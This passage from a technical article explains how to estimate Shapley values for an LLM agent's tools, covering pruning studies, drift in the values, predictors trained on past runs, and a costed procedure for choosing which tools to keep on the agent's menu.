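Even precise averages don't determine which tools to keep. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the Shapley axioms don't guarantee a good subset. Two recent studies prune agents without using Shapley values.

In *TokenEconomizer*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 60 coding tasks from six software projects. The agent had 23 tools on its menu at every turn, but it never called 16 of them, and three tools accounted for 98% of its calls. Their system removes a tool once it has gone unused for a set number of tasks, or earlier if a language model judges it irrelevant. It periodically restores the full menu, and any tool the agent then calls stays permanently. In tests on 277 tasks with Claude Code, this pruning cut costs by 13.2% with one model and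 17.7% with another, while the success rate fell by at most half a percentage point. Removing uncalled tools also eliminates any harm their descriptions do, but the method keeps a tool that the agent calls often for no benefit.

In *SHarP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran leave-one-out tests on modules, which included tools, blocks of instructions and other parts of an agent's software. They disabled each of 27 modules in the agent OpenHands in turn and ran 50 tasks each time, for a total of 1,350 runs, or $135 at $0.10 each. They protected any module whose removal significantly lowered success and removed the rest in stages, starting with those with the least evidence of saving tokens.

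Success on new GAIA tasks rose from 29.4% to 35.0% with 24 modules removed, but fell to 14.4% with all 27 removed. The fall is too large to be chance, but the rise may be, since the percentages suggest 180 runs per configuration and 35.0% was the best of several configurations.

Gao and colleagues also found that removing a module can make an agent more expensive. When an agent that searches scientific papers had no tool for submitting its answer, it kept searching and writing answers until it ran out of steps. A developer should therefore record the cost of every run as well as its result. The developer can use the same runs to compute a second set of Shapley values, which show how much each tool adds to the cost of a request. If a tool raises the success rate by 0.02 and the cost of a request by one cent, it is worth keeping when a successful answer is worth more than 50 cents.

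### When values expire

Shapley values describe one model with one set of tool definitions and one mix of requests. Changing the model can change all the values, and so can editing a tool's definition or renaming its MCP server, whose name the model also sees when it chooses a tool, according to *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026). In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), some edits to descriptions made GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model use a tool up to ten times as often. Newer models may be less sensitive to such edits.

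An update that adds one tool can also change the definitions of others. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of changing MCP servers, simulates updates that add one tool and rewrite the descriptions of related tools but keep their names and schemas. If another company runs the server, such an update may arrive without notice. The developer can save a copy of all the definitions with the Shapley values and compare it with the current definitions every day.

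If the developer has separate Shapley values for each type of request, they can recalculate a tool's average value without new runs when the mix of requests changes. Suppose web search has a value of 0.30 on research requests and 0.02 on account requests, which make up the rest of the traffic. If research falls from 50% of traffic to 20%, the average value of web search falls from 0.16 to 0.076.

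When changes are gradual, the developer can keep updating the values, as HiveMind does for its trading agents. *iSAGE* (2023) adapts SAGE to continuous streams of data. For the 20-tool agent, ten new orders a day would cost $21, or 0.2% of the daily bill. If each new order gets a weight of 1% in a running average, the standard error stays near 0.03, and each result loses half its weight in about a week.

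A sudden fall in a Shapley value can also reveal a fault. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in the input to a model that predicts the response to a bank's marketing, the month's SAGE value fell sharply. A tool's value might fall in the same way if its output format changed.

### Predicting values from past runs

A developer with many past explanations could train a model to predict the values for a new request without any reruns. Covert, Kim and colleagues showed in *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) that the estimates used for training can be very noisy, as long as they are right on average. They trained a network on rough Shapley estimates for images divided into 196 patches, and its predictions were more accurate than the estimates it had learned from. In another test, which measured the value of individual training examples, the correlation with the accurate values was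 0.58 for the rough estimates and 0.81 for the predictions.

The pooled runs described above could serve as training data, because a single random order gives an estimate that is right on average. Estimates from Liu and colleagues' SkillShapley would be less suitable, since the network would learn their bias. A thousand requests with one order each would cost $2,100. It isn't clear that this would be enough for agents, because the experiments covered images and tables, and in some of them 250 examples brought little benefit.

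In *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, Eslami (August 2026) proposed choosing which agents to call by predicting each agent's Shapley value minus its cost. The predictor would base its estimate on the task, the agent's record and the agents already at work. The system would contact agents with higher predicted values more often and use the results of finished tasks to improve the predictor.

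No one has tested this predictor. Eslami simulated eight invented agents and 500 invented tasks, but tested a simpler rule, which keeps adding the most useful remaining agent until the next one isn't worth its cost. That rule achieved 99.5% of the best possible result when given the true value of every team. It did worse under two conditions that are common with real tools, achieving 79% when the values were noisy and as little as 66% when some pairs of agents worked especially well together.

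The proposed formula also needs adjusting. It gives an agent with a predicted value of zero a 50% chance of being contacted. If 20 tools share a total gain of 1, their average value is 0.05, and the standard logistic curve that Eslami suggests turns this into a 51% chance. The system would contact useful and useless tools almost equally often unless the developer made the curve much steeper.

### A procedure for choosing a method

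1. **Start from the purpose.** To explain an answer while the user waits, credit the stored outputs. To audit a failure, repeat the request and then remove one tool at a time. The remaining steps are for choosing a menu.
2. **Measure the noise.** Run 100 requests twice with the full menu, which costs $20, and let d be the share whose result changes. For a standard error of e, random orders need at least d/e² requests with n + 1 runs each. If d is 0.2 and e is 0.02, a 20-tool menu needs 500 requests and 10,500 runs, or $1,050.
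3. **Choose a method for the size of the menu.** With up to eight tools, score every subset. Eight runs per subset cost $205 and give a standard error of at most 0.05. From nine to about 40 tools, use regression on random subsets paired with their complements, spread over many requests. With more than 40, treat each server as one player first, then examine the tools on the servers that matter.
4. **Adjust to the budget.** If the random orders in step 2 cost too much, regression can reach a standard error of 0.02 with about 2,500 runs, or $250, provided the tools' effects roughly add up. With less than about $40, use call logs to remove unused tools and restore the full menu regularly, as in *TokenEconomizer*.
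5. **Check rare requests.** Before deleting a tool, test it on the types of request most likely to need it.
6. **Test the shorter menu directly.** Run it and the full menu on the same 500 new requests. This costs $100 and, if d is 0.2, measures the difference in success with a standard error of 0.02. If the shorter menu does worse, restore the deleted tools one at a time, starting with those that had the highest values.
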